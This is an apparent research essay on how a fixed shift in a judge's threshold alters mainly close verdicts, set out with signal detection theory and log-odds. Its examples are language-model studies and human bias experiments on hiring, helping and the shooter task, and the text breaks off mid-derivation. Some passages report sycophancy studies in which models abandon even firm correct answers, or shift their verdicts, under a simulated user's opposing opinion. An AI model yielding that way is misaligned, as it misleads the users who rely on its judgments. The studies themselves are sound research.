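# Why irrelevant cues sway AI judgments mostly when the decision is close

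## How a fixed shift in the threshold changes close verdicts and spares clear ones

An irrelevant cue is information that should not affect a judgment but does. It can be the name on an application, another person's guess, or the order in which two answers appear. Psychologists have studied such effects in people for decades, and computer scientists now study them in large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which increasingly do the sorting and grading that people used to do. In both fields, the effect often looks largest when the evidence is nearly balanced. The simplest explanation is that the cue shifts the threshold, meaning the amount of evidence a judge requires, by the same amount in every case. Such a shift would change the verdict only in cases near the threshold.

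Suppose an insurance clerk must decide two water-damage claims. The first comes with dated photographs, a plumber's invoice for a burst pipe and a policy that covers burst pipes. The second comes with photographs of a damp wall and a letter from a plumber who thinks the pipe was probably at fault but cannot rule out rain. Someone then changes only the claimant's surname on each form. The clerk pays the burst-pipe claim under either name but pays the damp-wall claim under only one of them.

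The name could influence the clerk equally in both files and still change only the close verdict. The burst-pipe claim is so far above the threshold that a slightly higher threshold wouldn't change the outcome. The clerk may instead ignore names when the facts are plain and fall back on them when in doubt, which would produce the same pair of results.

From here on, a cue is any feature of the input that should not affect the verdict, or should affect it less than it does. Two versions of a case that differ only in the cue form a matched pair, and a verdict that changes between them is a flip. The margin of a case is the distance from its evidence to the point where the verdict would change, measured without the cue. A case is close if its margin is small and clear if its margin is large.

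### Evidence, threshold and two kinds of error

Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, makes this precise. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces its central idea to the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, who treated a sensation as a noisy measurement. If someone repeatedly lifts a 20-gram weight and an 18-gram weight, the lighter one will sometimes feel heavier. On this view, a person who then picks the wrong weight does so because noise made it feel heavier, not because they were guessing.

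The same model applies to the clerk. Valid claims tend to come with more evidence than invalid ones, but both kinds vary, so a graph of the evidence shows two overlapping bell curves. The clerk sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and pays every claim with evidence above it. The evidence doesn't determine where the cut-off belongs, so a clerk who mainly worries about paying fraudulent claims will set it higher than one who mainly worries about refusing honest ones.

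Paying a valid claim is a hit and paying an invalid one is a false alarm. Write H for the share of valid claims that the clerk pays and F for the share of invalid claims. The theory then yields two numbers, for which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, provide the standard tutorial:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.841) is 1 because 84.1% of the area under the curve lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the judge tells the two kinds of case apart. It is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A judge is reluctant to say yes when c is positive and inclined to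 say yes when c is negative.

Suppose a clerk pays 84.1% of valid claims and 15.9% of invalid ones, so z(H) is 1, z(F) is −1, d′ is 2 and c is 0. If a cue lowers the criterion by 0.5, the clerk pays 93.3% of valid claims and 30.9% of invalid ones. Now z(H) is 1.5 and z(F) is −0.5, so d′ is still 2. This is a criterion shift, in which the required evidence changes by the same amount for every case and sensitivity doesn't change.

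The only verdicts that changed were on claims whose evidence lay within half a unit below the old cut-off. This strip held 9.2% of the valid claims and 15.0% of the invalid ones. If valid and invalid claims are equally common, about 12% of all verdicts changed, each from a narrow refusal to a payment, and the other 88% stayed the same.

Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a shift in the threshold from a change in the ability to tell cases apart. Wixted gives the example of two people in a memory test. One recognises 84% of the faces seen earlier and wrongly "recognises" 16% of new ones, while the other scores 98% and 50%. Their average accuracies are 84% and 74%, yet both tell old faces from new about equally well (d′ of about 2), and the second person is just more willing to say "old". Two systems can also have similar accuracy but behave very differently. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026),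 in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two small language models on a test of when to call an outside software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even where it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, many of them wrongly.

There is good evidence that decision criteria move. In *Cross-task and cross-manipulation stability in shifting the decision criterion* (2018), Frithsen, Kantner and colleagues told 206 students that either 70% or 30% of the coming items would contain a target. The students required less evidence when targets were likely, in both memory and visual tests. In *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias* (2020), experimenters asked observers to catch targets in some blocks and to avoid false alarms in others. The average criterion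 (c) was −0.13 under the first instruction and 0.73 under the second, while sensitivity (d′) was similar.

Changing a language model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, has a similar effect. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, treated unsafe requests as the thing to detect and counted a refusal as a yes. The criterion, c, averaged 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering, and it shifted in the same direction in all 13 models. Prompt type explained about 29% of the variation in c not explained by other factors, compared with 8% for sensitivity, d′. Dong and colleagues moved the criterion by shifting a model's internal activations in a chosen direction, then training the original model to imitate the shifted copy. In four models, the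 criterion moved without a significant change in sensitivity.

These experiments show that thresholds can move on their own, but not whether a surname moves one, because instructions and base rates are legitimate reasons to move a threshold.

The simple formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, which isn't always true. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models on factual questions and found unequal widths in every condition, with ratios between 0.52 and 0.84. If the ratio is 0.6, lowering the criterion enough to raise z(F) by 0.5 raises z(H) by only 0.3, and the formula gives a 0.2 drop in d′ even though sensitivity hasn't changed. Small changes in d′ are therefore weak evidence against a pure criterion shift. An intervention can also resemble a threshold change without being one. Cacioli expected temperature, the setting that controls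 how randomly a model chooses words, to act like a criterion, but it changed both the criterion and the measured sensitivity.

### The same shift in log-odds

Hit rates describe many cases together. A single case is easier to follow using the probability of a yes verdict, and easier still using the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. Log-odds of 2 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 88% and 98.2%, and log-odds of −2 and −4 to 12% and 1.8%.

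Dong and colleagues describe a judge with a curve of this kind. Writing E for the evidence in a case,

probability of yes = σ(a(E − τ)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. The slope a measures sensitivity, and τ, the evidence at which yes and no are equally likely, is the criterion. The log-odds are therefore a(E − τ). Lower τ by some amount δ and the log-odds rise by aδ, whatever E is. A fixed change in the threshold adds the same quantity to every case, and that quantity is the push: how far the cue moves the log-odds of the verdict.

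A push of 0.5 raises a probability of 50% to 62%, 88% to 92%, and 98.2% to 98.9%. The gain is twelve percentage points in the balanced case, four in the next and less than one in the clearest, even though the push is the same size each time. The gains differ only because the S-shaped curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends.

(One technical wrinkle: if the noise follows a bell curve exactly, a fixed criterion shift is not quite a fixed push. A shift of half a standard deviation is worth 0.8 in log-odds at a probability of 50% and 1.3 at 97.7%. A push that looks somewhat larger in clear cases can still come from an ordinary criterion shift.)

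Many AI judges give only an answer, without a probability. Suppose such a judge always gives its likelier answer. A push toward yes then flips the verdict in cases that leaned no by less than the push, and in no others. If 160 cases are spread evenly between log-odds of −4 and +4, for example, a push of 0.5 toward yes flips only the ten between −0.5 and 0. A different mix of easy and hard cases would give a different count from the same push. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for multiple-choice questions, where the push must exceed the lead of the model's own answer over the one a user suggests.

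Chance alone also makes close cases look unstable. Language models often pick an answer at random in proportion to its probability. If such a model judges the same case twice with no cue, its answers differ half the time for a 50% case and about 3.5% of the time for a 98.2% case. Counting changed answers will therefore turn up many in close cases even if the cue has no effect.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked commercial language models for verdicts on 240 short moral stories, drawing 21 answers per story. A simulated user then expressed a fairly confident opinion on the other side. They also replayed each conversation without that opinion and subtracted the changes that occurred anyway. Across ten models, the opinion moved verdicts about 40 percentage points more on stories where the model's own answers had split than on stories where all 21 had agreed. Yet in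 the three models that moved most, the unanimous stories accounted for about half of the total movement because there were so many of them.

A constant shift of 2.5 in log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 92%, but raises a probability of 0.1% only to 1.2%. The first increase is 41 points larger, even though the cue's influence is the same in both cases. Because arithmetic alone can produce a larger effect in close cases, such an effect does not by itself show that a special mechanism operates only under doubt.

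### Four accounts of the same pattern

Measuring the push separately at each margin could reveal one. Four accounts make different predictions about the push. The invented numbers below illustrate each prediction for a cue that favours yes, in cases that start out balanced or leaning no.

| Account | Push at 50% yes | Push at 12% yes | Push at 1.8% yes | Probability of yes with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
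| Constant push | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62%, 18%, 2.9% |
| Push that grows with uncertainty | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 73%, 18%, 2.0% |
| Changed reading of the evidence | varies with content | varies with content | varies with content | no fixed pattern |
| Compliance | 0.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 70% throughout |

Moving the threshold has the same effect as pushing every case by the same amount. This also happens if the judge treats the cue as one more small piece of evidence, since by Bayes' rule an independent piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. A stated base rate is the clearest example. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, after telling them that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts. Going from 20% to 80% raises the prior odds of AI authorship from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal judge's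 log-odds should rise by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text.

Six base models, which had learned only to predict text, moved too little, by 0.18 to 1.40 on average, but they moved almost uniformly, with a standard deviation between texts of 0.08 to 0.33. After post-training, the further training that turns such a model into an assistant, five of the six moved by 3.67 to 10.93, and the standard deviation between texts reached 3.14. Part of that increase reflects the more extreme log-odds that post-trained models give in general. Still, each model should be checked for a constant push, even when the information ought to carry the same weight in every text.

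If a judge uses the cue as a tie-breaker, the push grows with uncertainty. The clerk looks at the surname only if the photographs and the plumber don't settle the matter, so the name has almost no influence in the burst-pipe case. People usually mean this when they say that bias fills the gaps left by the facts. Counting verdicts makes it hard to distinguish this pattern from a constant push. In the clearest cases in the table, the two accounts give 2.9% and 2.0%, and detecting a gap that small with reasonable confidence would take roughly four thousand verdicts under each condition. The patterns are much easier to distinguish using log-odds read directly from a model, but log-odds can't be read from a person.

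The cue may instead change how the judge reads the evidence. For example, the judge may read the plumber's hesitation as honesty under one surname and as evasion under the other. The size of the cue's effect then depends on whether the file contains ambiguous evidence, so two claims with the same margin can move by different amounts. If the changed reading helps valid and invalid claims by different amounts, d′ also changes.

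But if the rereading raises the evidence equally in every case, it has the same effect on signal detection measures as a lowered threshold. Witt, Taylor and colleagues demonstrate this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer with outward-pointing tails than with inward-pointing ones. They simulated ten observers who sorted 5 cm and 7 cm lines into short and long, and made each line appear 13% longer or shorter depending on its tails. The tails changed the computed c but not d′, even though the observers' cut-off stayed at 6 cm.

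This confusion has misled researchers. When two moving objects meet on a screen, people more often report a bounce if a sound plays at that instant. Witt and colleagues describe an experiment in which the sound changed c but not d′. The experimenters concluded that the sound affected people's decisions, and they found no sign that it affected what people saw, but the measurements are consistent with either effect. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* (2018) makes the same point about shifted response curves. Without a direct measure of the internal state, a shift in the criterion explains them as well as a shift in the evidence does. Finding that a cue adds a constant push therefore establishes the pattern of its effect, but not whether it moves the criterion or the evidence.

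Compliance works differently because the judge gives way to the cue itself, and strong evidence offers little protection. If a judge yields 70% of the time whatever the case, the push must be larger for firmer answers, since they are harder to overturn. Yao and colleagues found something close to this in conversation. When a simulated user replied to a model's correct answer with a different one, several assistants gave up nearly all of even their firmest answers. The same suggestion placed in the original question had moved each model by a roughly constant amount. So one cue can fit different accounts depending on where it appears. The accounts can also combine, with a cue pushing every case slightly and changing how the judge reads a few.

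### What makes a case close

So far, "close" has meant only that a verdict is near the point where it would change. A case can be close for more than one reason, and the reason may change a cue's effect.

The damp-wall claim was close because there was a fair amount of evidence and it pointed both ways. Another claim might be close because evidence is missing, as when the file contains only a form with a sum of money on it. A third might be close because the standard is vague. Everyone may agree that a pipe had been dripping for three days, but more photographs won't settle whether that caused the "sudden" damage the policy covers.

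If the margin is small enough, a constant push tips the verdict whether the evidence is balanced, the file is almost empty, or the standard is vague. The other accounts treat these cases differently. Balanced evidence gives a judge a lot to reinterpret, and the cue can add weight to one half of the file at the expense of the other. An almost empty file leaves little to reinterpret, but a judge may rely on the surname more because it may be the only apparent information about the claimant. An empty file isn't always a close case, though, since a clerk who refuses every undocumented claim has a wide margin on it. A vague standard leaves the threshold itself unsettled, so a cue can influence which meaning of "sudden" the clerk applies.

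An explicit standard does not necessarily make a judge more discerning. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested system prompts at three levels of clarity. The vague prompt told the model to "prioritize safety". The explicit one named a condition, such as declining if the request could enable physical harm, and the most detailed one added a default for uncertain cases. Clearer prompts made the models more willing to refuse but did not reliably improve their ability to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones. The experiment did not test whether a clearer rule also weakens the effect of irrelevant cues.

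How a researcher measures closeness also matters. Huang and Zhang call a story close if the model's own 21 answers split, which mixes doubt from all three sources. An external scale can separate them, but it may not match which cases are difficult for the judge. Dong and colleagues computed by rule how much a tool would help, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, on a scale from −3 to +3. No model said yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1, so labelling the +1 questions close and the +3 questions clear would have marked a difference that did not reliably change the models' answers.

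It is safer to estimate the margin from the judge's own answers without the cue. This is easy with a language model but much harder with people, because a clerk who sees the same file 21 times will not give 21 fresh verdicts. An experimenter can instead design cases to be close, for instance by making a candidate strong on one count and weak on another, but then has to check that they are near the threshold.

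## People choosing job candidates with strong, weak and mixed records

*Aversive Racism and Selection Decisions* (Dovidio and Gaertner, 2000) provides the best-known evidence that bias shows up in doubtful cases and disappears in clear ones. Dovidio and Gaertner asked white students to judge a candidate for a peer-counselling job from excerpts of an interview. Each student saw one candidate, who was either Black or white and whose qualifications were strong, weak or ambiguous. One group took part in 1988–89 and another in 1998–99. Both groups treated Black and white candidates alike when the qualifications were clearly strong or clearly weak, and favoured white candidates when the qualifications were ambiguous, even though the later group reported less prejudice.

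The effect was fairly large, with an average size of d = 0.65 according to Aberson (2003) in *Aversive Bias Toward Gay Men?*. Here d is the gap between two groups in standard deviations, not the d′ of signal detection theory. Multiplying by 1.81, the usual conversion, gives a shift of about 1.18 in log-odds. For candidates right at the threshold, a shift that size corresponds to recommending 64% of white candidates and 36% of Black ones.

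### Having an excuse

Dovidio and Gaertner designed the experiment to test a theory called aversive racism, which *On the Nature of Contemporary Prejudice* (Dovidio, Pearson and colleagues, 2008) describes at length. According to the theory, many white Americans sincerely believe in racial equality but also have negative feelings about Black people, often without knowing it. They don't discriminate when the right decision is obvious, because doing so would look like racism to other people and to themselves. But if they can find another reason to turn a Black person down, the negative feelings influence their decision, and they can still think of themselves as fair.

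The theory therefore predicts that irrelevant cues sway people more when they are less certain, although it attributes this to the excuse that uncertainty gives them. In a hiring exercise, the effect of having an excuse is hard to separate from the effect of a close decision, because an ambiguous interview both brings the candidate near the threshold and gives people a respectable reason to say no.

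An older experiment by the same two researchers separates them better. In 1977, Gaertner and Dovidio staged an emergency in front of white participants. Dovidio and colleagues report that participants who believed they were the only witness helped Black and white victims equally often, more than 85% of the time. Those who thought there were other witnesses helped white victims 75% of the time and Black victims 37.5% of the time.

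Going from 75% to 37.5% takes a push of 1.6. If the same push had acted on people who thought they were alone, and they helped white victims 85% of the time, they would have helped Black victims about 53% of the time. Even starting from 95%, the rate would have dropped to 79%. So a constant push fits these results badly, even allowing for a ceiling. Closeness doesn't explain much either, because the presence of other witnesses reduced help for white victims only from somewhat above 85% to 75%. The bigger change was that participants could now tell themselves someone else would step in.

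Another experiment in the same review is even harder to reconcile with a constant push, which can look bigger or smaller depending on the case but can't change direction. Rogers and Prentice-Dunn (1981) had white male students give what they believed were electric shocks to a partner. Students whose partner had not provoked them gave somewhat weaker shocks to Black partners than to white ones. Students who had overheard their partner call them "dumb" and "stupid" gave substantially stronger shocks to Black partners than to white ones.

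Studies of helping show a similar pattern. *Differences in Helping Whites and Blacks*, by Saucier, Miller and Doucet, pooled 48 tests and found almost no overall difference (d = 0.03). Discrimination against Black people was more likely when participants could explain away a refusal, for instance because helping took longer, and averaging over all the situations would hide this. But people presumably also help less often when helping takes longer. When nearly everyone helps, a bias has little visible effect, and the same bias is easier to see when fewer people do. The pooled result therefore fits aversive racism but doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the bias is constant.

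### Giving the weaker credential more weight

*Processes in Racial Discrimination* (Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner, 2002) shows how an excuse could work in university admissions. Some applicants in the study had conflicting credentials, such as strong entrance-exam scores and weak school grades, or the reverse. Participants who scored relatively high on a measure of prejudice recommended Black applicants with mixed records less strongly than comparable white applicants. They gave more weight to the weaker credential when the applicant was Black and to the stronger one when the applicant was white.

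Weighting credentials differently by race is not the same as requiring more evidence from Black applicants. Suppose an applicant scores +2 on the exam and −2 on grades, and a fair judge weights the two equally, for a total of 0. Putting 60% of the weight on the weaker credential gives −0.4, while putting 60% on the stronger one gives +0.4. If the applicant's race determines which credential gets more weight, the same record's score differs by 0.8 depending on race.

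If the weights add up to one, an applicant who scores +2 on both credentials always totals 2, and one who scores −2 on both always totals −2. Reweighting therefore has no effect when the credentials agree, whereas a criterion shift reduces every applicant's margin over the threshold by the same amount, including those who pass easily.

The two explanations also predict different results for an applicant who is mediocre at everything. This applicant scores 0 on both credentials, which gives the same total as +2 and −2, so the two decisions are equally close. A higher criterion hurts both applicants equally, while reweighting hurts only the one whose credentials conflict. An experiment to distinguish the explanations therefore needs both mixed and mediocre records with the same margin, and it can't group them together as "ambiguous".

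Mock-jury experiments also show something like reweighting, with a defendant's race affecting how much one piece of evidence counts. In a study by Johnson and colleagues (1995), which Dovidio and colleagues describe, white participants' judgments of guilt did not detectably differ between Black and white defendants when all the evidence was admissible. Some participants also saw damaging but inadmissible evidence, which raised their judgments of guilt for the Black defendant but not for the white one.

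I would be an overreading, though, to treat stated weights as a record of how people reached a decision.

A participant may reject a Black applicant first and then name the weaker credential as the reason. In that case, race would influence the decision directly, and the weight given to each credential would only be a justification.

### Whether a constant push would give the same result

A bias of constant strength changes the chance of selection most when that chance is near 50%, so it could look like discrimination confined to candidates with mixed records. Whether this could explain the hiring result depends on how close to 0% or 100% the chances of selection were for the weak and strong candidates.

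Aberson's experiment provides realistic rates because it used materials adapted from Dovidio and Gaertner's. Participants recommended the comparison candidate 88% of the time when the qualifications were strong, 84% when they were ambiguous and 27% when they were weak. The table applies the push of 1.18 to those rates and to three others for comparison.

| Recommended without the push | Recommended with the push | Gap in percentage points |
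|---|---|---|
| 97% | 91% | 6 |
| 88% | 69% | 19 |
| 84% | 62% | 22 |
| 50% | 24% | 26 |
| 27% | 10% | 17 |
| 3% | 1% | 2 |

If students recommended nearly all the strong white candidates and almost none of the weak ones, a constant push would produce gaps at either end small enough to be mistaken for no discrimination. In a group of thirty, a gap of six points is about two people. But at recommendation rates of 88% and 27%, the gaps would be nearly as large as the one for the ambiguous candidate. A constant push can therefore explain the results through floor and ceiling effects only if the clear cases are very clear.

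Small groups make this harder to settle. Researchers would need about 70 people judging each candidate to detect a fall from 88% to 69% four times out of five. With only 30 per candidate, they could easily miss that fall but find a significant gap for the ambiguous candidate, which would appear to show that bias depends on ambiguity. Testing that requires comparing the gaps with one another, preferably in log-odds.

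The participants also rated how strongly they would recommend the candidate, which leaves more room for very high or low judgments to shift than a yes or no does. In Aberson's version, the comparison candidates averaged 7.5, 6.8 and 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, so a uniform shift of about a point would fit at every level. This makes the lack of discrimination against candidates with clearly strong or weak records somewhat more persuasive, but the evidence for bias when records are mixed is still much firmer than the evidence for fairness when they are clear.

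### Later experiments with the same layout

Two later experiments also used strong, mixed and weak candidates, and neither found the pattern. Aberson asked 195 heterosexual students to help choose someone to run a campus HIV/AIDS awareness programme. The candidate, always a man, mentioned either an ex-girlfriend or an ex-boyfriend. Students recommended the gay candidate 97% of the time when his record was strong, 77% when it was mixed and 27% when it was weak. The figures for the heterosexual candidate were 88%, 84% and 27%. The seven-point gap for the mixed record is in the predicted direction, but just over thirty students judged each version, so it amounts to about two people. In a logistic regression, which works in log-odds, the effect of sexual orientation did not detectably depend on qualifications.

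The result is weaker evidence about close cases than the labels suggest. The "ambiguous" heterosexual candidate, at 84% (log-odds of 1.7), was farther from the threshold than the "weak" one, at 27% (log-odds of −1.0). For the weak candidates, the gay and heterosexual rates were identical. Aberson also points out that the job may have favoured gay candidates, since participants might associate gay men with HIV/AIDS work. Prejudice against gay men also need not work the same way as prejudice against Black people.

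Watkins (2022), in *Gender and race effects on job candidate evaluation over time*, tested the effect of race on hiring with 342 American adults recruited online, who considered a Black or white woman for an engineering internship. They read her résumé, then saw her photograph with a poor, average or very good interview, then read a writing sample. Better interviews led to more hiring. Race made no significant difference overall (p = 0.36), and its effect did not vary significantly with the quality of the interview (p = 0.82).

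This is evidence against both a constant push and the ambiguity account. A push of 1.18 would have cut hiring of the Black candidate by roughly twenty percentage points overall, which would be hard to miss with about 170 people judging each woman. So these participants weren't applying a bias as large as the one from 2000 and hiding it in the clear cases.

Neither experiment gave participants much opportunity to reweight the criteria, however. Watkins's average candidate had an average résumé, an average interview and an average writing sample, so the evidence conflicted little. Aberson's ambiguous candidate had no listed experience, so evidence was missing rather than conflicting. Watkins did ask participants to rank the criteria behind their decisions, and the candidate's race had no meaningful effect on the rankings.

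One result from Watkins does look like aversive racism. The participants who most strongly disagreed that it is rational to judge individuals by racial stereotypes were the ones who tended to hire the average white woman over the average Black woman. This fits the theory, which describes people who reject stereotypes but discriminate under ambiguity, though Watkins had expected the opposite and calls the pattern paradoxical. The difference was borderline (p = 0.054) and came from one of many comparisons, so it deserves little weight.

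Even if race has more influence when the choice between candidates is unclear, that influence doesn't always favour white candidates. *The Judgment Bias Task* (Axt, Nguyen and Nosek) describes an experiment by Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) in which participants chose between a Black and a white college applicant with different strengths. Participants favoured the Black applicant whichever set of strengths that applicant had. Education Week (2017) reports that education professionals choosing members of an academic honor society similarly applied a lower admissions criterion to Black applicants. The researchers suggested that Black applicants may have seemed more impressive relative to what the professionals expected.

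Axt and colleagues offer a better way to measure such effects. In one version of their task, each participant accepts or rejects 64 applicants to an honor society based on two grade averages, recommendation letters and an interview score. The researchers convert these into a total out of 16, which is 13 for the less qualified half of the applicants and 14 for the more qualified half. Because each participant makes many decisions and the totals determine the right answers, the researchers can calculate d′ and c separately for each social group. In nine studies with more than 9,000 participants, they found favouritism towards physically attractive people and towards members of the participant's own group. But because all the applicants are nearly equal, the task can't show whether the same bias would affect decisions about an applicant with a total of 8 or 16.

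### Better résumés in the labour market

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent fictitious résumés to real employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago newspapers, randomly assigning each a white-sounding or Black-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. The gap was larger for better résumés, the opposite of what we would expect if good qualifications protected applicants from bias. According to J-PAL, a research centre that summarises field experiments, higher-quality résumés brought 30% more callbacks than lower-quality ones for white-sounding names, and no significant increase for Black-sounding names.

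A constant push doesn't predict this. Most résumés get no callback, and when probabilities are low, adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the callback rate by nearly the same factor each time. With a constant push, a better résumé should therefore have brought about 30% more callbacks under either name. If it had brought Black applicants no more callbacks at all, the white advantage would have been about 30% among weaker résumés and 70% among stronger ones, and the push would have doubled from 0.26 to about 0.52 in log-odds. The push probably grew less than that, since Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2003 working paper reports a "far smaller increase" for Black applicants, not zero.

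The finding contradicts the idea that strong credentials protect people, but it less clearly contradicts the idea that closeness matters. Strong candidates in the laboratory were well above the threshold. When most résumés get no reply, even a strong one is below the threshold, though closer to it than a weak one. If an irrelevant cue has more effect when the decision is more uncertain, its effect should therefore be larger for the stronger résumé. But a 30% rise in callbacks moves the log-odds by only about a quarter of a unit, so the cue's effect would have to be extraordinarily sensitive to closeness to change much between the two résumés.

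More plausibly, employers gave less weight to the credentials of applicants with Black-sounding names, or didn't read that far. Either would make employers less sensitive to those applicants' quality, which a criterion shift alone would not do. A recruiter who stops at the name doesn't learn whether the rest of the résumé makes the decision close.

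## Threshold or evidence: the shooting task and the detection of AI-written text

Calculating a person's criterion takes many decisions, each with a right answer, but most participants in the hiring experiments judged only one candidate. Psychologists collected such decisions with a simple video game, which they designed with a real shooting in mind. In February 1999, four New York police officers killed Amadou Diallo, an unarmed West African immigrant who had reached into his pocket in a dark doorway. Nobody can establish whether the officers would have waited longer if he had been white, but an experimenter can vary the race of a man in a picture and count participants' mistakes.

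### Shooting armed men and sparing unarmed ones

Correll, Park and colleagues introduced the game in *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002). Players see a series of empty parks, pavements and station halls. A man then appears in one of them, holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone, wallet or drinks can. The player presses one button to shoot and another to hold fire. Ten Black and ten white men posed for the pictures, and each appears twice with a gun and twice without, so a man's race doesn't predict whether he is armed. The scoring favours shooting, because players lose 20 points for shooting an unarmed man but 40 for failing to shoot an armed one.

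Students who had 850 milliseconds to respond made few mistakes, and race mainly affected their speed. They shot armed Black men 10 milliseconds sooner than armed white men, and took 11 milliseconds longer to hold fire on unarmed Black men than on unarmed white men. When another group had only 630 milliseconds, race affected their mistakes. Of every 20 unarmed men of each race, they shot 3.3 Black men and 2.4 white men on average. Of every 20 armed men of each race, they failed to shoot 1.5 Black men and 2.5 white men.

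If a gun is the thing to detect and shooting counts as a yes, d′ was 2.48 for Black men and 2.47 for white men, so the students could tell guns from phones equally well for both groups. The criterion, c, was −0.24 for Black men and 0.03 for white men. Correll and colleagues concluded that the students needed to see less threat to shoot a Black man than a white man.

The race gap in mistakes was more than three times as large under the short deadline as under the long one, but the effect of race on the log-odds of shooting, calculated from the average error rates, hardly changed. With 630 milliseconds to decide, being Black raised a target's log-odds of being shot by 0.56 if he was armed and by 0.37 if he was not, an average of 0.46. In the two groups of students who had 850 milliseconds, the average was 0.47. The shorter deadline made the decisions closer, so an effect of about the same size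 changed more of them. These figures are based on few mistakes, though, and the four estimates behind the second average range from 0.18 to 0.69.

The criterion suggests otherwise. The gap in c between Black and white men was 0.27 under the short deadline, but only 0.08 and 0.09 in the two groups with more time. Some of that difference probably comes from the calculation. The z of a 0% error rate is infinite, so researchers must replace the 0% with a small rate. A player who makes no mistakes then gets a c of about zero for both races, however biased the player is.

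Police officers train for decisions like these. In *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll, Park and colleagues compared 124 Denver officers and 113 officers from 14 states with 127 Denver residents. They then tested smaller groups in Denver with the shorter deadline.

| Players | Deadline | d′, white men | d′, Black men | c, white men | c, Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (2002) | 630 ms | 2.47 | 2.48 | 0.03 | −0.24 |
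| Denver residents | 850 ms | 3.24 | 3.12 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Denver officers | 850 ms | 3.50 | 3.54 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Officers from 14 states | 850 ms | 3.43 | 3.42 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Denver residents | 630 ms | 1.47 | 1.39 | −0.19 | −0.30 |
| Denver officers | 630 ms | 2.17 | 2.39 | −0.12 | −0.07 |

The residents set a lower criterion for Black men at both deadlines. The officers were better at spotting guns, and their criteria differed little by race. However, the evidence that officers are less biased than residents is modest. The race gap in the criterion (c) did not differ significantly across the three groups at the long deadline (p = 0.16), and the difference was borderline at the short deadline (p = 0.059), where only 31 officers took part.

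The officers' response times were about as biased as everyone else's. All three groups took 13 to 16 milliseconds longer to hold fire on unarmed Black men than on unarmed white men, and shot armed Black men 8 to 12 milliseconds sooner than armed white men. Practice had a similar effect. When 58 students played the game twice a day on two days, the race gap in c disappeared in the second game each day, while the gap in speed remained. A target's race can evidently affect how people reach a decision without producing a race gap in c.

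### Starting point, drift and boundaries

In *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2017) analyzed response times as well as choices. They used the drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of evidence that moves between two boundaries, "shoot" and "don't shoot".

If the total's starting point is halfway between the boundaries, the player has no initial preference. If it is nearer to "shoot", the player needs less evidence to shoot than to hold fire. As the player takes in the scene, each moment adds a noisy piece of evidence to the total. The drift rate is the average strength of that evidence. It is positive if the evidence favours shooting, negative if it favours holding fire, and close to zero if the object is hard to make out.

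The player responds when the total reaches a boundary. Setting the boundaries farther apart makes decisions slower but leads to fewer mistakes, because the noise has more time to cancel out. A fourth quantity is the time it takes to register the picture and press the button.

Race could produce the usual pattern of errors and response times in two ways. Players might start nearer to "shoot" when the man is Black, or the evidence might drift more towards "shoot". The first possibility is awkward because it requires players to register the man's race before they begin to weigh up what he is holding, even though the man and the object appear at the same instant.

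In four experiments with white students, Pleskac and colleagues found no sign that the students started closer to a decision to shoot when the man was Black. Across the pictures used in all four experiments, the starting point differed by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Race changed the drift, as the table shows. Positive numbers mean the evidence favoured shooting more when the man was Black, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

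| Experiment | Deadline | Change in drift, armed men | Change in drift, unarmed men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 850 ms | 0.62 (0.29 to 0.96) | 0.09 (−0.26 to 0.43) |
| 2 | 630 ms | 0.34 (0.06 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.24 to 0.31) |
| 3 | 750 ms | 0.06 (−0.18 to 0.31) | 0.28 (0.04 to 0.52) |
| 4 | 630 ms | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.39) | 0.22 (0.06 to 0.38) |
| Combined | various | 0.19 (0.01 to 0.39) | 0.13 (−0.05 to 0.32) |

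The boundaries were also slightly farther apart for Black men, by 0.04 in the combined data. Players may have been taking extra care to avoid a biased mistake, but extra care doesn't remove a bias in the drift. Wider boundaries reduce mistaken shootings of unarmed Black men, but they also make players even less likely to hold fire on armed Black men than on armed white ones.

### Why a change in drift looks like a lower criterion

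Suppose the total starts halfway between the boundaries. Write δ for the drift rate and α for the distance between the boundaries, with the noise set to one unit. The standard formula for the model then simplifies to

log-odds of shooting = αδ.

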